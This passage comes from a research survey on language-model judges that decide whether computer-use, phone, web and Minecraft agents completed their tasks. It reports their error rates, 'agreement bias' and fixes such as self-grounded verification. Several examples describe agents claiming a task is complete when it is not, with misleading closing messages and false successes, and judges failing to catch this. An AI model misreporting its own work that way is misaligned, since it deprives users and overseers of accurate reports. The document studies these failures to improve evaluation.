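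Sun and colleagues found a similar order when they compared judges' verdicts with those of existing benchmarks' scripts. The best judges reached close to 90% agreement with the scripts on AndroidWorld's phone tasks and came within about six points of that on WebArena, but they disagreed with about a quarter of the verdicts on OSWorld's desktop tasks. The scripts probably explain part of this gap, since AndroidWorld's closely match human labels while OSWorld's reject some correct work. Wan and colleagues had people recheck 71 runs, from another collection, on which a Codex judge and the scripts disagreed. The reviewers, who weren't told which verdict came from the judge, agreed with it more often than with the scripts.

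### Why desktop work is hard to judge

Errors can be harder to spot in long runs. In one AgentHorizon recording of 115 steps, the user had asked for a logo with a triangular accent, but the person doing the task drew a pentagon. The later steps recoloured the shape and exported the image correctly, so the end of the recording looks like finished work. To catch the error, a judge has to compare the shape with the instruction, and nothing in the last steps prompts it to do so. Checking is slow for people too. Reviewers took an average of 15 minutes to check each of the 850 swapped recordings.

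The statistics on run length are less clear than that example. On OSWorld, Sun and colleagues found that judges' accuracy fell from 76% to 57% on runs of more than 16 steps, while what they call the false positive rate rose from 20% to 37%. Those numbers are consistent only if the rate is a share of all runs rather than of failed runs. Long runs fail more often, which would raise such a share even if judges were no worse at spotting failures. This may be why Andrade and colleagues found the opposite pattern among failed runs alone.

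Specialised software creates a different problem because judging a run requires knowledge of what correct work looks like in that program. In one CUARewardBench task, the agent was supposed to enlarge the text on the screen but magnified the whole screen instead. GLM-4.5V accepted the run because it failed to distinguish between Ubuntu's separate settings for the two. In a spreadsheet run from OSReward, the agent entered a plausible formula and saved the file, but the formula returned zero even though the source data were visibly nonzero.

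Desktop screens also hold more small elements than phone screens. In CUARewardBench, an agent struck through a line of text but missed the last few characters, and GLM-4.5V did not detect the error. The Youtu-Agent Team sorted 53 of that model's wrong verdicts by cause. The largest group, 19, came from faulty reasoning after the model had correctly identified the relevant facts, while 16 came from misreading the screen and 8 from a lack of software knowledge. In one of the reasoning errors, the model first concluded that the agent had correctly set the decimal separator to a comma, then rejected that conclusion after further reasoning.

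Finally, the result of desktop work is often a file, and a screenshot may not show what the file contains. In one task, an agent used the image editor GIMP to compress a picture to under 600 KB. No screenshot showed the new size, so the judge could not confirm that the agent had succeeded, though a script could have checked by reading the file. Only one of the 53 errors was of this kind, but CUARewardBench contains only short runs that annotators could label, so it may understate how often such errors occur.

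In longer recordings, the evidence is often missing or unclear. The AgentHorizon annotators made 850 recordings of themselves following their own instructions, and the reviewers excluded 327 because they could not determine whether the work met the request.

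## Judging success in games

A game program usually keeps an exact record of its world, whereas a screenshot of a desktop may not show what a file contains. In Minecraft, where players dig up blocks, make tools from them and build whatever they like, the program tracks each player's position, health and inventory and the type of every block. A few lines of code can check many goals against that record. Other goals, such as building a house, have no agreed test even when the full record is available.

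*MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) divides its Minecraft tasks by whether code can readily check for success. Each of its 1,581 "programmatic" tasks, such as surviving for a set number of days, comes with a function that determines success or failure from the state of the world. Its 1,560 "creative" tasks, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside, have no such function. A few creative goals, such as finding an ocean, are well defined but would take too much computing to check. The simulator has no list of ocean locations, so the check would require scanning the whole world.

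In other games, researchers cannot access the game's state. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent for 3D virtual worlds whose developers could not rely on exact state or handmade rewards. They had Google's Gemini model propose tasks and score the attempts, then trained the agent on the scored attempts.

### Voyager's self-verification

Voyager plays Minecraft by writing short programs. GPT-4 proposes a task and writes code for it, the code runs in the game, and a separate GPT-4 call judges the result. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, call this last step self-verification. The judge gets no images, because the version of GPT-4 available at the time accepted only text. It receives:

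- the task, with some general advice about it from GPT-3.5;
- the agent's health, hunger, position, equipment and full inventory;
- the time, the type of terrain, the nearby blocks and the contents of chests.

The judge returns its reasoning, a true-or-false verdict and, if the task failed, a critique that suggests how to complete it. If the verdict is true, the agent saves the code in its skill library under a description written by GPT-3.5. For each later task, it retrieves the five most relevant programs, which new code can reuse. If the verdict is false, the critique goes into the prompt for the next attempt. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

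Even when the judge has the exact game state, it often has to infer an event from its effects. In the prompt's worked examples, rotten flesh in the inventory means the agent has killed a zombie, and a full hunger bar means it has eaten. Both signs can mislead because the judge sees only the state after the run. The flesh could have come from a zombie killed earlier, and the agent may have started with a full hunger bar.

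Wang, Xie and colleagues report that the judge also sometimes failed to recognise spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. The judge's prompt has a worked example for zombies but none for spiders. After a false negative like this, the agent goes through more rounds on a task it has already done. A false positive does more lasting harm because it adds faulty code to the library, where later programs can build on it. Wang, Xie and colleagues do not report how often either error occurred.

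Without its self-verification judge, Voyager discovered 73% fewer different items, a larger drop than from removing any other kind of feedback. This shows that the judge was useful, but not how accurate its verdicts were, because nobody compared them with what had happened in the game.

Removing the judge also took away its critiques and made the agent spend four rounds on every task, even if its first program had worked. The agent could attempt only 40 tasks within the 160-round limit. Some of the drop probably comes from those wasted rounds, and even a judge that made many mistakes could have prevented most of them. Measuring the judge's accuracy would require a different experiment, such as comparing its verdicts with a scripted check of the inventory before and after each run.

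### Three logs and a shelter

Suppose the task is to collect three logs. If the agent had *n*₀ logs at the start and *n*₁ at the end, and neither used nor stored any in between, it succeeded when

$$n_1 - n_0 \geq 3$$

In one of the worked examples in Voyager's prompt, the task is to mine three wood logs and the inventory holds two oak logs and two spruce logs. The correct verdict is success, because any wood counts and extra logs don't matter. The only judgment needed is what counts as a log, so a script can apply the same rule by adding up every type of log. The script can also subtract the starting count. Voyager's judge is never given the earlier inventory, so it could pass an agent that already had three logs and mined none.

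Suppose the task is to build a shelter. The game can list every block the agent placed, but the list doesn't show whether the blocks form a shelter. Whoever writes a script to check this has to decide whether a hole in a hillside counts, whether there must be a door, and how large a gap in the roof is acceptable. An evaluator can instead leave these questions to a model that judges from images, as they could with a human judge. But the model may make mistakes that a block count can't. For example, a picture taken from the front doesn't show that the back wall is missing.

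*VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) gave Voyager's judge a screenshot from the agent's viewpoint along with the usual text, and replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o. The agent tried ten times to build each of five structures: a pole, a wall, a staircase, a portal and a pyramid. The judge accepted 20 of the 50 attempts, and a manual check found that 18 of those 20 had succeeded. Both false positives were among the four pyramids it accepted. The judge's precision was 90%, but with only 20 accepted attempts, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 70% to 97%.

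*MineCEraft* (2026) avoids judging from images by making building goals specific enough for scripts to check. An expert in construction engineering designed the tasks, and varying the dimensions, materials and counts produced 723 of them. A script could also check a shelter task if the instruction specified a stone room five blocks wide with one door. The task would then test whether the agent can follow a plan, rather than whether it can work out what a shelter needs.

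Exact rules can be wrong too. For *MineExplorer* (2026), annotators watched videos of an agent's runs and compared their own judgment of each milestone with the automatic rule's result.

### Video judges compared with people

Fan and colleagues scored their creative tasks with MineCLIP, a model that measures how well a short video matches a piece of text. They trained it on 640,000 clips from YouTube videos of Minecraft, paired with what the players were saying. Unlike the other judges described so far, MineCLIP produces only a score, without reasons. A run passes if its average score is above a threshold.

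People collected 100 successful and 100 failed runs for each of four creative tasks: finding a portal, finding an ocean, digging a hole and laying carpet. MineCLIP's F1 at telling them apart was between 97% and 100%, which means at most about five errors in each task's 200 runs. However, a few frames can show success at any of these tasks.

Fan and colleagues also tried five more complex goals, using 50 YouTube clips of each as the successes. The better of MineCLIP's two versions on the house task had these scores:

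| Goal | F1 |
|---|---|
| Ride a minecart | 95.9% |
| Build a fence | 91.4% |
| Build a swimming pool | 85.0% |
| Build a farm | 78.7% |
| Build a house | 63.7% |

If the test had equal numbers of successes and failures, a program that accepted every clip would have an F1 of 67%, so MineCLIP's result for houses is poor. The successes were clips that human players had posted, so the test is also weak evidence of how well MineCLIP would judge the half-finished houses an agent might leave.

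*MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses a general model instead. Its published results come from a later revision that used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. GPT-4o first writes criteria for the task, then looks at every 30th frame of the video and scores six aspects of the run, including task progress, efficiency and creativity.

The 91.5% alignment with human ratings that Zheng and colleagues report measures how well the judge picks the better of two runs, not how often it correctly calls a run a success or failure. Experienced players compared pairs of runs on the same task, and the test used the 236 pairs in which they preferred one run. The 91.5% is the F1 for picking the preferred run, averaged over the six aspects. For task progress, the aspect closest to success, the F1 was 84.0%. Even a perfect score would not show that the judge can tell whether a task is finished, because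 it could correctly prefer a shelter with two walls to no shelter without recognizing that both are failures.

When GPT-4o judged task progress from video, its F1 was 100% for survival and exploration, 85% for building, 73% for mining and 62% for crafting. It scored lowest on mining and crafting even though an inventory count can settle most of those tasks exactly.

Zheng and colleagues also compared scores for single runs and found a correlation of 0.78 between the judge's scores for task progress and people's, close to the 0.83 between one person and another. *APT* (2024) reports a higher correlation, 0.988, between a model's ratings of Minecraft structures and those of 22 people. Correlations cannot be converted into error rates, because a judge that rated every building far too highly by the same amount would have a correlation of 1 and could still accept many failures.

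Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) measured yes-or-no verdicts directly in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*. They used a simulated house where agents follow instructions such as placing a cactus to the left of a sofa. They trained a version of DeepMind's Flamingo model on about 547,000 human-labeled episodes, then tested it on new episodes. The table compares it with a model another team designed specifically for this house.

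| Test episodes | Flamingo: balanced accuracy | Specialised model: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training episodes | 83.4% | 80.6% |
| Familiar tasks, new agents | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| New tasks, new agents | 59.3% | 49.9% |

People scored about 88% on this measure because they sometimes disagreed with one another, and guessing would score 50%. Flamingo came fairly close to people on familiar tasks but was only slightly better than guessing on new ones. Without the extra training, it was close to guessing on all tasks. Much stronger models have since replaced Flamingo, so these figures do not describe current judges, but they show that a judge's accuracy on familiar tasks may not carry over to new ones. This matters for agents like Voyager that keep inventing their own tasks.

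The way Du and colleagues combined verdicts also favours acceptance. They split each episode into clips and counted the episode as a success if the model accepted any clip. If the model had a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each clip, independent of the others, it would accept about 14% of failed episodes with three clips and 40% of those with ten.

### Measuring progress through a game

A full game can take hours, so some benchmarks divide it into milestones. *FlashAdventure* (2025) covers 34 short adventure games, most of which have 4 to 12 milestones. Its judge, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, takes over the game where the agent stopped and plays on to check what the agent achieved. In a detective game, for example, it can open the notebook and count the suspects found so far. In most games, it checks the milestones in order and stops at the first one the agent has not reached.

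On 300 samples, this judge agreed with people 94% of the time. It did better on step-by-step milestones than on those that required counting several items. The judge had the list of milestones, so it did not have to decide what counted as progress. The 94% doesn't show whether the judge tended to give agents too much credit or too little.

In *PlaySuite*, Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2026) needed a way to judge runs in 5,734 games, too many to write milestones for each. Their judge model, Qwen3.5-9B, lists events in a video of each run, such as a higher score or a new area. A fixed rule then converts the events into one of five levels: none, minimal, partial, substantial or completed.

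Six people rated 60 of the videos. The judge was within one level of a person's rating in 90.4% of comparisons, and two people were within one level of each other in 93.0%. This measure is lenient because a program that always answered "minimal" would be within one level of "none", "minimal" and "partial", and the agents made at least partial progress in only a minority of games.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.624 among the six people and 0.605 with the judge as a seventh rater. The drop looks small partly because only 6 of the 21 pairs of raters include the judge. The two figures imply an alpha of roughly 0.56 between the judge and a person, so the judge agreed with people somewhat less than another person would have.

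### Games that agents build

In several studies from 2026, a coding agent writes a game instead of playing one, and a judge decides whether the game meets the specification. These studies report clearer error rates than most studies of agents that play games.

*SWE-Game* (2026) compares executable checks with a model that watches video, using both to judge the same kind of work. People labelled 1,200 statements about 100 games, most of them about game mechanics, and found 452 correct and 748 defective. The executable checks had a balanced accuracy of 92.6%, compared with 78.4% for the video judge. The published figures imply that the video judge accepted about a quarter of the defective items, roughly four times the rate for the executable checks. This is the most direct evidence here that executable checks are better than watching video for judging exact goals.

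In *OCTAVE* (2026), a judge read each game's source code while people played the game. The players accepted 75.9% of the requirements as satisfied, but the judge accepted only 46.9%. Some of the judge's apparent errors may be faults that the players missed, especially since only one person assessed each game. But the judge and the players ranked eight coding systems in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.95. A judge can therefore be far too strict about individual requirements and still rank systems usefully, if it is about equally strict with all of them.

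The table puts these results next to those for VoyagerVision, where the agent was building inside Minecraft.

| Study | Evidence used | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and Suglia, July 2025 | Screenshot and game state | 6% (2 of 32) | 0% (0 of 18) |
| *SWE-Game*, September 2026 | Executable checks | 6% (43 of 748) | 9% (41 of 452) |
| *SWE-Game*, September 2026 | Video | 25% | 19% |
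| *OCTAVE*, November 2026 | Source code | 19% (11 of 58) | 44% (81 of 183) |

Other judges play the finished game. In *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (2026), GPT-5.5 and three annotators each had ten minutes per game to play 200 games and mark them against the same rubric. The annotators did not see GPT-5.5's verdicts, and GPT-5.5 agreed with the annotators nearly as well as they agreed with one another.

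*WebGameBench* (2026) tested how reasoning effort affects such a judge's accuracy. On a set of 43 games, the judge's accuracy in deciding whether a game was usable rose from 66.7% with medium effort to 82.1% with high effort and 85.0% with the highest. The last increase amounts to about one game. When the judge also had to separate excellent games from merely usable ones, its accuracy was 50.0%, mainly because it marked down 12 games that people had rated excellent.

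### What the shortage of error rates means

Few studies use human labels to measure how often judges are wrong about agents that play games. Among the studies here, only Smyth and Suglia's reports separate counts of false positives and false negatives for such an agent, and it covers 50 attempts at five structures. The others report a correlation, an F1 score or a single accuracy figure. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, argues that game judges need to be validated against evidence from the games.

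Researchers need the judge's recall and false positive rate to correct a judged success rate in a game or to estimate how many of Voyager's saved programs work. Rates from web or phone tasks are a poor substitute because they vary widely between agents and benchmarks, even on the same platform. Researchers can avoid the problem for goals like collecting logs by running each saved program again in a fresh world and counting the items it collects. For goals like building a shelter, they would need people to inspect a random sample of both accepted and rejected attempts, preferably by walking around the building in the game.

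## Why judges accept partial success

When a judge accepts a failed run, the agent has often done much of what the user asked. In OSReward, Sun and colleagues found that judge models often accepted failed runs in which the agent declared the task complete. A judge may miss the unfinished part, or notice it and pass the run anyway.

### Kinds of failed run that judges accept

Lù and colleagues studied the mistakes a GPT-4o judge made on AgentRewardBench and described the common types. In one type, the judge misses part of the instruction, as in the cereal run, where it counted a box in the cart as a purchase.

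In another run, the judge misread the agent's final action. The user wanted the minimum driving time from the Animal Rescue League of Pittsburgh to Schenley Park. The agent brought the time up on the screen but then reported the task as impossible. The judge correctly noted that the screen displayed the travel time and accepted the run, though the user never got an answer. In other cases, the judge repeated a mistaken claim from the agent's reasoning.

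Wang and colleagues counted such errors on phone tasks. They ran five existing judging methods on two judge models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and collected the runs that at least four of the five methods misjudged. An error that four methods share is less likely to come from the wording of one prompt. Wang and colleagues sorted the wrongly accepted runs into three groups:

- **Broken constraint.** The user asked for the nearest parking lot. The agent opened one from a list of search results, and no judge checked whether it was the nearest.
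- **Partial completion.** The user asked for a note with a certain name and text in the app Markor. The agent typed both but never saved the note, so the file did not exist.
- **A screen that merely looks right.** The user asked which one-way flight from Hong Kong to London on 31 August was cheapest. The agent reached a results page with the right cities and date but never identified the cheapest flight.

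| Errors shared by at least four methods | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted despite a broken constraint | 5 | 27 |
| Accepted despite partial completion | 5 | 27 |
| Accepted because the screen looked right | 8 | 17 |
| All wrongly accepted failures | 18 | 71 |
| All wrongly rejected successes | 30 | 7 |

Two people independently sorted 30 of these errors and agreed on 29, but the groups are similar. The flight search, for example, could also count as partial completion. In all three groups, the agent did something close to the request and the judge failed to check what remained.

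Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrongly accepted 71 of the failed runs in the collection (16%), while GPT-5-mini wrongly accepted 18 (4%). Seventeen of those 18 were also among Qwen's 71. Some failures therefore seem convincing to very different judges, although Wang and colleagues think the shared cases may be ambiguous.

### Agreement bias

Andrade and colleagues named this leniency "agreement bias" in work first posted in July 2025. They define it as a judge's tendency to approve an agent's flawed runs, even with carefully written instructions and extra computation. Its main sign is that the judge accepts nearly all successful runs but catches few failed ones.

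The test covered about 1,300 runs. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted the 910 VisualWebArena tasks and succeeded on 47%. UI-TARS-1.5, a model trained to operate computers, attempted OSWorld's 369 tasks and succeeded on 22%. The judges received every screenshot and action, but not the agents' written reasoning. They chose one of three labels: "success" if the agent had done everything necessary, "partial success" if it had done most of it, and "failure" if its steps were mostly wrong. Only "success" counted as acceptance, so a judge could label unfinished work "partial success" without accepting it.

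The table gives results for six of the judge models. The averages weight the two benchmarks equally.

| Judge model | Failures caught: VisualWebArena | Failures caught: OSWorld | Failures caught: average | Successes accepted: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 26% | 42% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 31% | 49% | 40% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 63% | 55% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 76% | 64% | 90% |
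| o4-mini | 59% | 83% | 71% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 86% | 78% | 86% |

Among all the models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest average, 34%, and GPT-5 had the highest, 78%. Andrade and colleagues' summary describes detection rates "as low as 50%", but several models fell below that. The stronger models caught more failures but accepted somewhat fewer successes. None of these models is newer than August 2025.

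The reference labels came from scripts, so some of the "failures" that judges accepted may have been correct work. Andrade and colleagues first repaired VisualWebArena's scripts, fixing faulty text matching, wrong answers and requirements that the instruction never mentioned. The repairs raised the scripts' precision from 85% to 100% and their recall from 58% to 92%, measured against AgentRewardBench's human labels. If the repaired scripts missed 8% of successes here too, about 8% of the labelled failures were really successes, and a perfect judge would have rejected about 92% of the labelled failures, well above even GPT-5's rate.

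The repairs did not cover OSWorld, where Dong and colleagues' audit found that 8 of 57 recorded failures were actually correct work. At that rate, a perfect judge would appear to catch only about 86% of failures, which matches GPT-5's figure. The comparison is rough because the audit used a small sample and other agents' runs. It suggests that the weaker models really are lenient on OSWorld, but that GPT-5's apparent leniency may come mostly from incorrect labels.

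Judges find failures especially hard to catch in short runs. On VisualWebArena, three judge models caught on average 40% of the failures in runs of up to five steps and 65% in runs of more than 20. An agent that has spent 20 steps without finishing has often strayed visibly from the task, while one that stops after four may have left out only a price comparison or the checkout.

### Fixes that changed little

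Andrade and colleagues tried several common ways of improving a judge, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge model.

| Judge | VisualWebArena: failures caught | Successes accepted | OSWorld: failures caught | Successes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict without step-by-step reasoning | 44% | 91% | 60% | 97% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 47% | 90% | 63% | 97% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, majority of eight | 48% | 92% | 62% | 97% |
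| Pan and colleagues' criteria | 53% | 83% | – | – |
| Extended reasoning | 55% | 90% | 73% | 95% |
| Extended reasoning, majority of eight | 55% | 91% | 71% | 95% |

Asking the judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict helped by only three points. Its reasoning often justified the agent's actions. For example, one user wanted to buy the least expensive red blanket in a shop's blanket category. The agent searched for "red blanket", opened a result and put it in the cart without comparing prices or checking out. The judge wrote that the agent had executed all the necessary steps correctly.

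Pan and colleagues' separate criteria for each type of task helped more but lowered recall by seven points. Their judge also sees only the last screenshot, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the criteria. On the blanket run, the judge identified that the agent had not compared prices and labeled its closing message misleading, but still marked the run as a success because a red blanket was in the cart.

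Extended reasoning, where the model works through a problem at length before answering, helped more than any other change in the table, but the judge still missed 45% of the VisualWebArena failures. Giving the judge a web search tool did not help. The judge caught 44% of failures with the tool and 47% without it.

Andrade and colleagues also tried 28 ways of asking the judge for a verdict, including numerical scores, reworded labels and criteria in a different order. The judge's answers still clustered at the favourable end. When it rated its confidence in success on VisualWebArena, 74% of the ratings fell in the top tenth of the scale, although fewer than half the runs had succeeded. It also rarely chose "uncertain" when that was an option.

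### Why voting fails

A majority vote returns the verdict the judge gives most often. It removes occasional errors, but if the judge's most likely verdict on a run is wrong, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Andrade and colleagues sampled eight verdicts for each VisualWebArena run and found that 91% of the verdicts on successful runs were correct, compared with 48% on failed runs.

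A simple example shows why voting leaves such an average almost unchanged. Suppose half of the failures are obvious and half are deceptive, and a single verdict has a 90% chance of catching an obvious failure but only a 10% chance of catching a deceptive one. Single verdicts then catch 50% of all failures on average. If the votes on each run are independent, a majority of nine catches 99.9% of the obvious failures and 0.1% of the deceptive ones, which makes the judge more consistent but still catches 50% overall.

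Seen across a whole set of runs, the votes are strongly correlated because they tend to be right or wrong together. By a standard statistical formula, *n* votes with correlation *ρ* carry as much information as this many independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated this correlation for judges of written answers. It was between 0.94 and 0.97 for groups of votes from one Qwen3 model, and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models. Nine votes are equivalent to about 1.05 independent votes at a correlation of 0.95, and to about 1.4 at 0.70.

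Using different judge models can lower the correlation, but it doesn't help if they all lean the same way. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes a similar pattern among general-purpose judges, which recognise valid outputs well but miss many invalid ones, and calls it "agreeableness bias". Ordinary voting did not correct it. Letting a minority of rejecting judges overrule the others worked better, but this can't help when hardly any judge rejects an invalid output.

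A majority vote discards some useful information, since a run with five success votes out of eight is more doubtful than one with eight. Andrade and colleagues used 605 labelled VisualWebArena runs to learn how the share of success votes relates to real success, then tested the resulting cut-off on the other 305. The judge caught 68% of failures, compared with 40% under a majority vote, but its recall on successful runs fell from 93% to 77%. The method also needs hundreds of labelled runs similar to those it will judge. Applying the same correction to the judge's stated confidence barely helped, because so many runs had nearly identical ratings.

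### How it differs from other biases

Language models also tend to favour their own text. Agreement bias appears to be a separate effect, because it persists when the judge and the agent use models from different companies and the judge never sees the agent's reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 63% of failures both for an agent built on Gemini 2.0 Flash and for one built on GPT-4o. If it favoured its own model family, it should have caught a smaller share of the Gemini agent's failures.

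Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 47% of the failures when the agent also ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Self-preference may not be the reason, because Gemini 2.0 Flash also did worse on that agent's runs, catching 28% of its failures compared with 42% of the GPT-4o agent's. The Gemini 2.5 agent was the most successful of the three, so its failures were probably more convincing. The judge's ability also matters, since Gemini 2.0 Flash caught far fewer failures than Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same runs.

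A judge that compares two answers shows position bias if it changes its verdict when the answers swap places. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that one MiniMax model did this in 14.7% of cases. For a judge that reads a single run, the nearest equivalent is changing the order or wording of its criteria. The judges in Andrade and colleagues' tests still leaned towards success after those changes.

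Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, such as by endorsing a user's mistaken opinion. In these tests, no user gave an opinion, and the prompt included an instruction not to assume that the agent's work was right or wrong. However, the prompt also described "stop" as the action an agent issues when it believes the task is complete, so a run that ends with "stop" implies that the agent succeeded. The experiments therefore separate agreement bias from flattery of a user, but not fully from deference to the agent.

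### Possible causes

Andrade and colleagues think the judge often has knowledge of what a task requires but fails to use it when evaluating a plausible run. They tested this with four versions of the same judge on VisualWebArena.

| Version | Failures caught | Successes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 47% | 90% |
| Describes how such tasks are normally done, then judges, in one answer | 49% | 90% |
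| Gives the description in a separate call, with nearly the same prompt | 67% | 85% |
| Gives the description in a separate call, with its own prompt | 71% | 84% |

The model and its knowledge are the same in every row. Asking for a description helped only when the model wrote it before seeing the run. After seeing the run, the model tended to write a description that fitted what the agent had done. These results are good evidence that the model has knowledge it doesn't use, but they don't show why. Andrade and colleagues suggest that during pretraining, their first training on large amounts of text, models store knowledge in a form that some kinds of question fail to retrieve. They base this on earlier research with text models, and none of their own experiments varied the pretraining.

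Another possible cause is training on people's ratings of a model's answers, which may teach the model that agreeable answers score well even when they are wrong. This is also conjecture, because none of these studies compared judges before and after such training. Nor does this training alone easily explain why some widely used models are strict judges, since nearly all widely used models are trained partly on human ratings.

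Missing evidence causes some errors. In *OpenComputer* (2026), people labelled 120 desktop runs. Scripts that could inspect the applications' state agreed with the human labels on 113 runs, while a language model judge working from the screenshots and the agent's record agreed on 95. Some of the faulty runs looked approximately right on screen.

Missing evidence doesn't explain why a judge accepts a run, because it can also lead a judge to reject one. In one phone task, the agent added songs to a playing queue through a menu but never opened the queue, and most of the GPT-5-mini judges ruled the run a failure because they could not see the result. In a VisualWebArena run, the agent named a location at its first step, although nothing on the screen supported it. The judge accepted the answer, reasoning that the location must be on the product page, which the agent had never opened.

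Judges also fail to use information they have. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) gave a judge on Claude Sonnet 4.5 the full task specification, and its AUROC for detecting false successes barely changed, from 0.640 to 0.632. On AppWorld, where agents complete tasks by changing a database, judges treated long sequences of calls as signs of success even when every call only read data. A checklist stating that read-only calls cannot complete a task that requires a change raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 0.394 to 0.537, barely better than guessing. These tests gave judges more information about the task but not about the state of the database after the run, so they do not rule out missing evidence as a cause of the judges' errors.

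A judge can understand a run correctly and still accept partial success because its standard is lenient. The NNetNav judge's prompt, for example, allows a passing score for a mostly complete task. Andrade and colleagues tested a milder form of leniency by removing the "partial success" label. With only "success" and "failure" available, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 36% of VisualWebArena failures instead of 47%, presumably because it moved some nearly finished runs up to "success". On OSWorld, the share fell only from 63% to 61%. Using more than three levels brought no further benefit. The scale therefore accounts for part of the leniency, but most of it remains when the judge has a label for unfinished work.

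### Writing the standard before reading the run

Andrade and colleagues turned the separate description into a remedy called self-grounded verification. In the first step, the model receives only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes how people normally complete such a task. In the second, it receives that description together with the whole run and gives a verdict. If *q* is the task, *s*₁ the first screenshot and *τ* the run, the two steps are

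$$k \sim P(k \mid q, s_1), \qquad v \sim P(v \mid q, \tau, k)$$

where *k* is the description and *v* the verdict. An ordinary judge goes straight to *P*(*v* | *q*, *τ*). Because *k* doesn't depend on *τ*, the model cannot lower the standard to match the run. WebJudge's key points and Rosset and colleagues' rubrics apply the same principle, since a model writes both from the task alone.

In one task, the user asked for the cheapest deodorant with the word "killer" on the packaging. The agent searched, put the first result in the cart and stopped, and the ordinary judge accepted the run. The two-step judge first listed steps that included sorting by price, checking the packaging and going through the checkout. It labelled the run a partial success because the agent had neither checked the packaging nor compared prices. Its reasoning did not mention the missing checkout, even though checkout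 was on its list. The two-step judge might therefore have passed an agent that compared prices properly but still stopped at the cart.

The next table compares the ordinary and two-step judges, averaged over VisualWebArena and OSWorld.

| Judge model | Failures caught: ordinary | Failures caught: two-step | Successes accepted: ordinary | Successes accepted: two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 34% | 51% | 96% | 90% |
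| GPT-4.1 mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 78% | 90% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 71% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

With the remedy, judges caught 8 to 25 percentage points more of the failures across all 14 configurations tested. Recall fell by 1 to 6 points in 13 of them and rose by 3 in the other. Recall could fall further on a single benchmark, as when GPT-4.1 mini lost 10 points on VisualWebArena.

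Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the agent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on VisualWebArena, the remedy caught 24 points more of the failures and lost 6 points of the successes. With 910 runs and a 47% success rate, that is about 116 more failures caught and 26 more successes rejected. If those changes stayed the same for other agents, accuracy would improve whenever

$$0.24(1-s) > 0.06s$$

which holds for any success rate *s* below 80%. For an agent that succeeds more often than that, the lost successes would outnumber the extra failures caught.

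Greater strictness doesn't explain the whole gain, because the two-step judge was also better at telling successes from failures. When Andrade and colleagues gave both judges eight samples per run and a cut-off learned from labelled runs, the ordinary judge accepted 77% of successes and caught 68% of failures, while the two-step judge accepted 79% and caught 78%. The ten-point gain amounts to only about 16 runs. Measured against human labels on AgentRewardBench's VisualWebArena runs, the two-step method also raised precision from 73% to 80% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 80% to 86% with o4-mini.

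The first step doesn't require a strong model. Descriptions from the weaker Flash-Lite worked nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash's own, and web search did not improve them. Combining descriptions from three model families worked best, catching 76% of VisualWebArena failures with a recall of 82%.

Some of the lost recall may come from lenient scripts. In one run, the agent had to buy the least expensive canvas print with grapes. It searched, bought the first result and passed the script. The two-step judge rejected the run because nothing showed that this print was the cheapest. In other cases, the judge added a requirement. One user would accept an item from either Ohio or Pennsylvania, but the judge required the cheapest across both states. Andrade and colleagues do not report how many of the rejected successes were of each kind.

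A better description of the task also cannot help when the judge misreads an image. In two of the remaining errors, the judge and the agent both miscounted objects in a picture.

### Judges that are too strict

In Wang and colleagues' analysis, GPT-5-mini more often made the opposite mistake. Of the 48 runs that at least four methods misjudged, 30 were successes that the judges rejected. In 12 of these, the judges relied too heavily on the final screenshot. In one of those 12, the agent created the requested subfolder and then moved to another screen, and the judges missed the earlier evidence.

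The judges rejected nine more runs because they were unfamiliar with what the annotators counted as success. For example, one instruction was "Start chatting in message", and the agent opened a new conversation with the recipient field ready. The annotators counted that as success, but the judges expected a sent message. The judges' reading is defensible, so this may be more a disagreement about the task than an error. In the other nine rejections, the screen didn't show the change or didn't explicitly confirm it.

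The judging methods partly explain this strictness. Two of the five show the judge only the last screenshot, so it can easily miss earlier evidence. With SPA-Bench's method, which shows every screenshot, GPT-5-mini rejected under 5% of successful runs and accepted 15% of failed ones, calculated from its published scores. So the same model can be strict or lenient depending on what it is shown.

Results from *AgentHorizon* (October 2026) vary in the same way. Lù and colleagues gave some judge models the whole recording in a single call and ran others as coding agents, which could choose what to inspect. Several did both. These are some of the results on the main test set:

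| Judge model | Procedure | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Coding agent | 10% | 34% |
| GPT-5.5 | Single call | 19% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Coding agent | 29% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Single call | 53% | 14% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | Coding agent | 48% | 23% |
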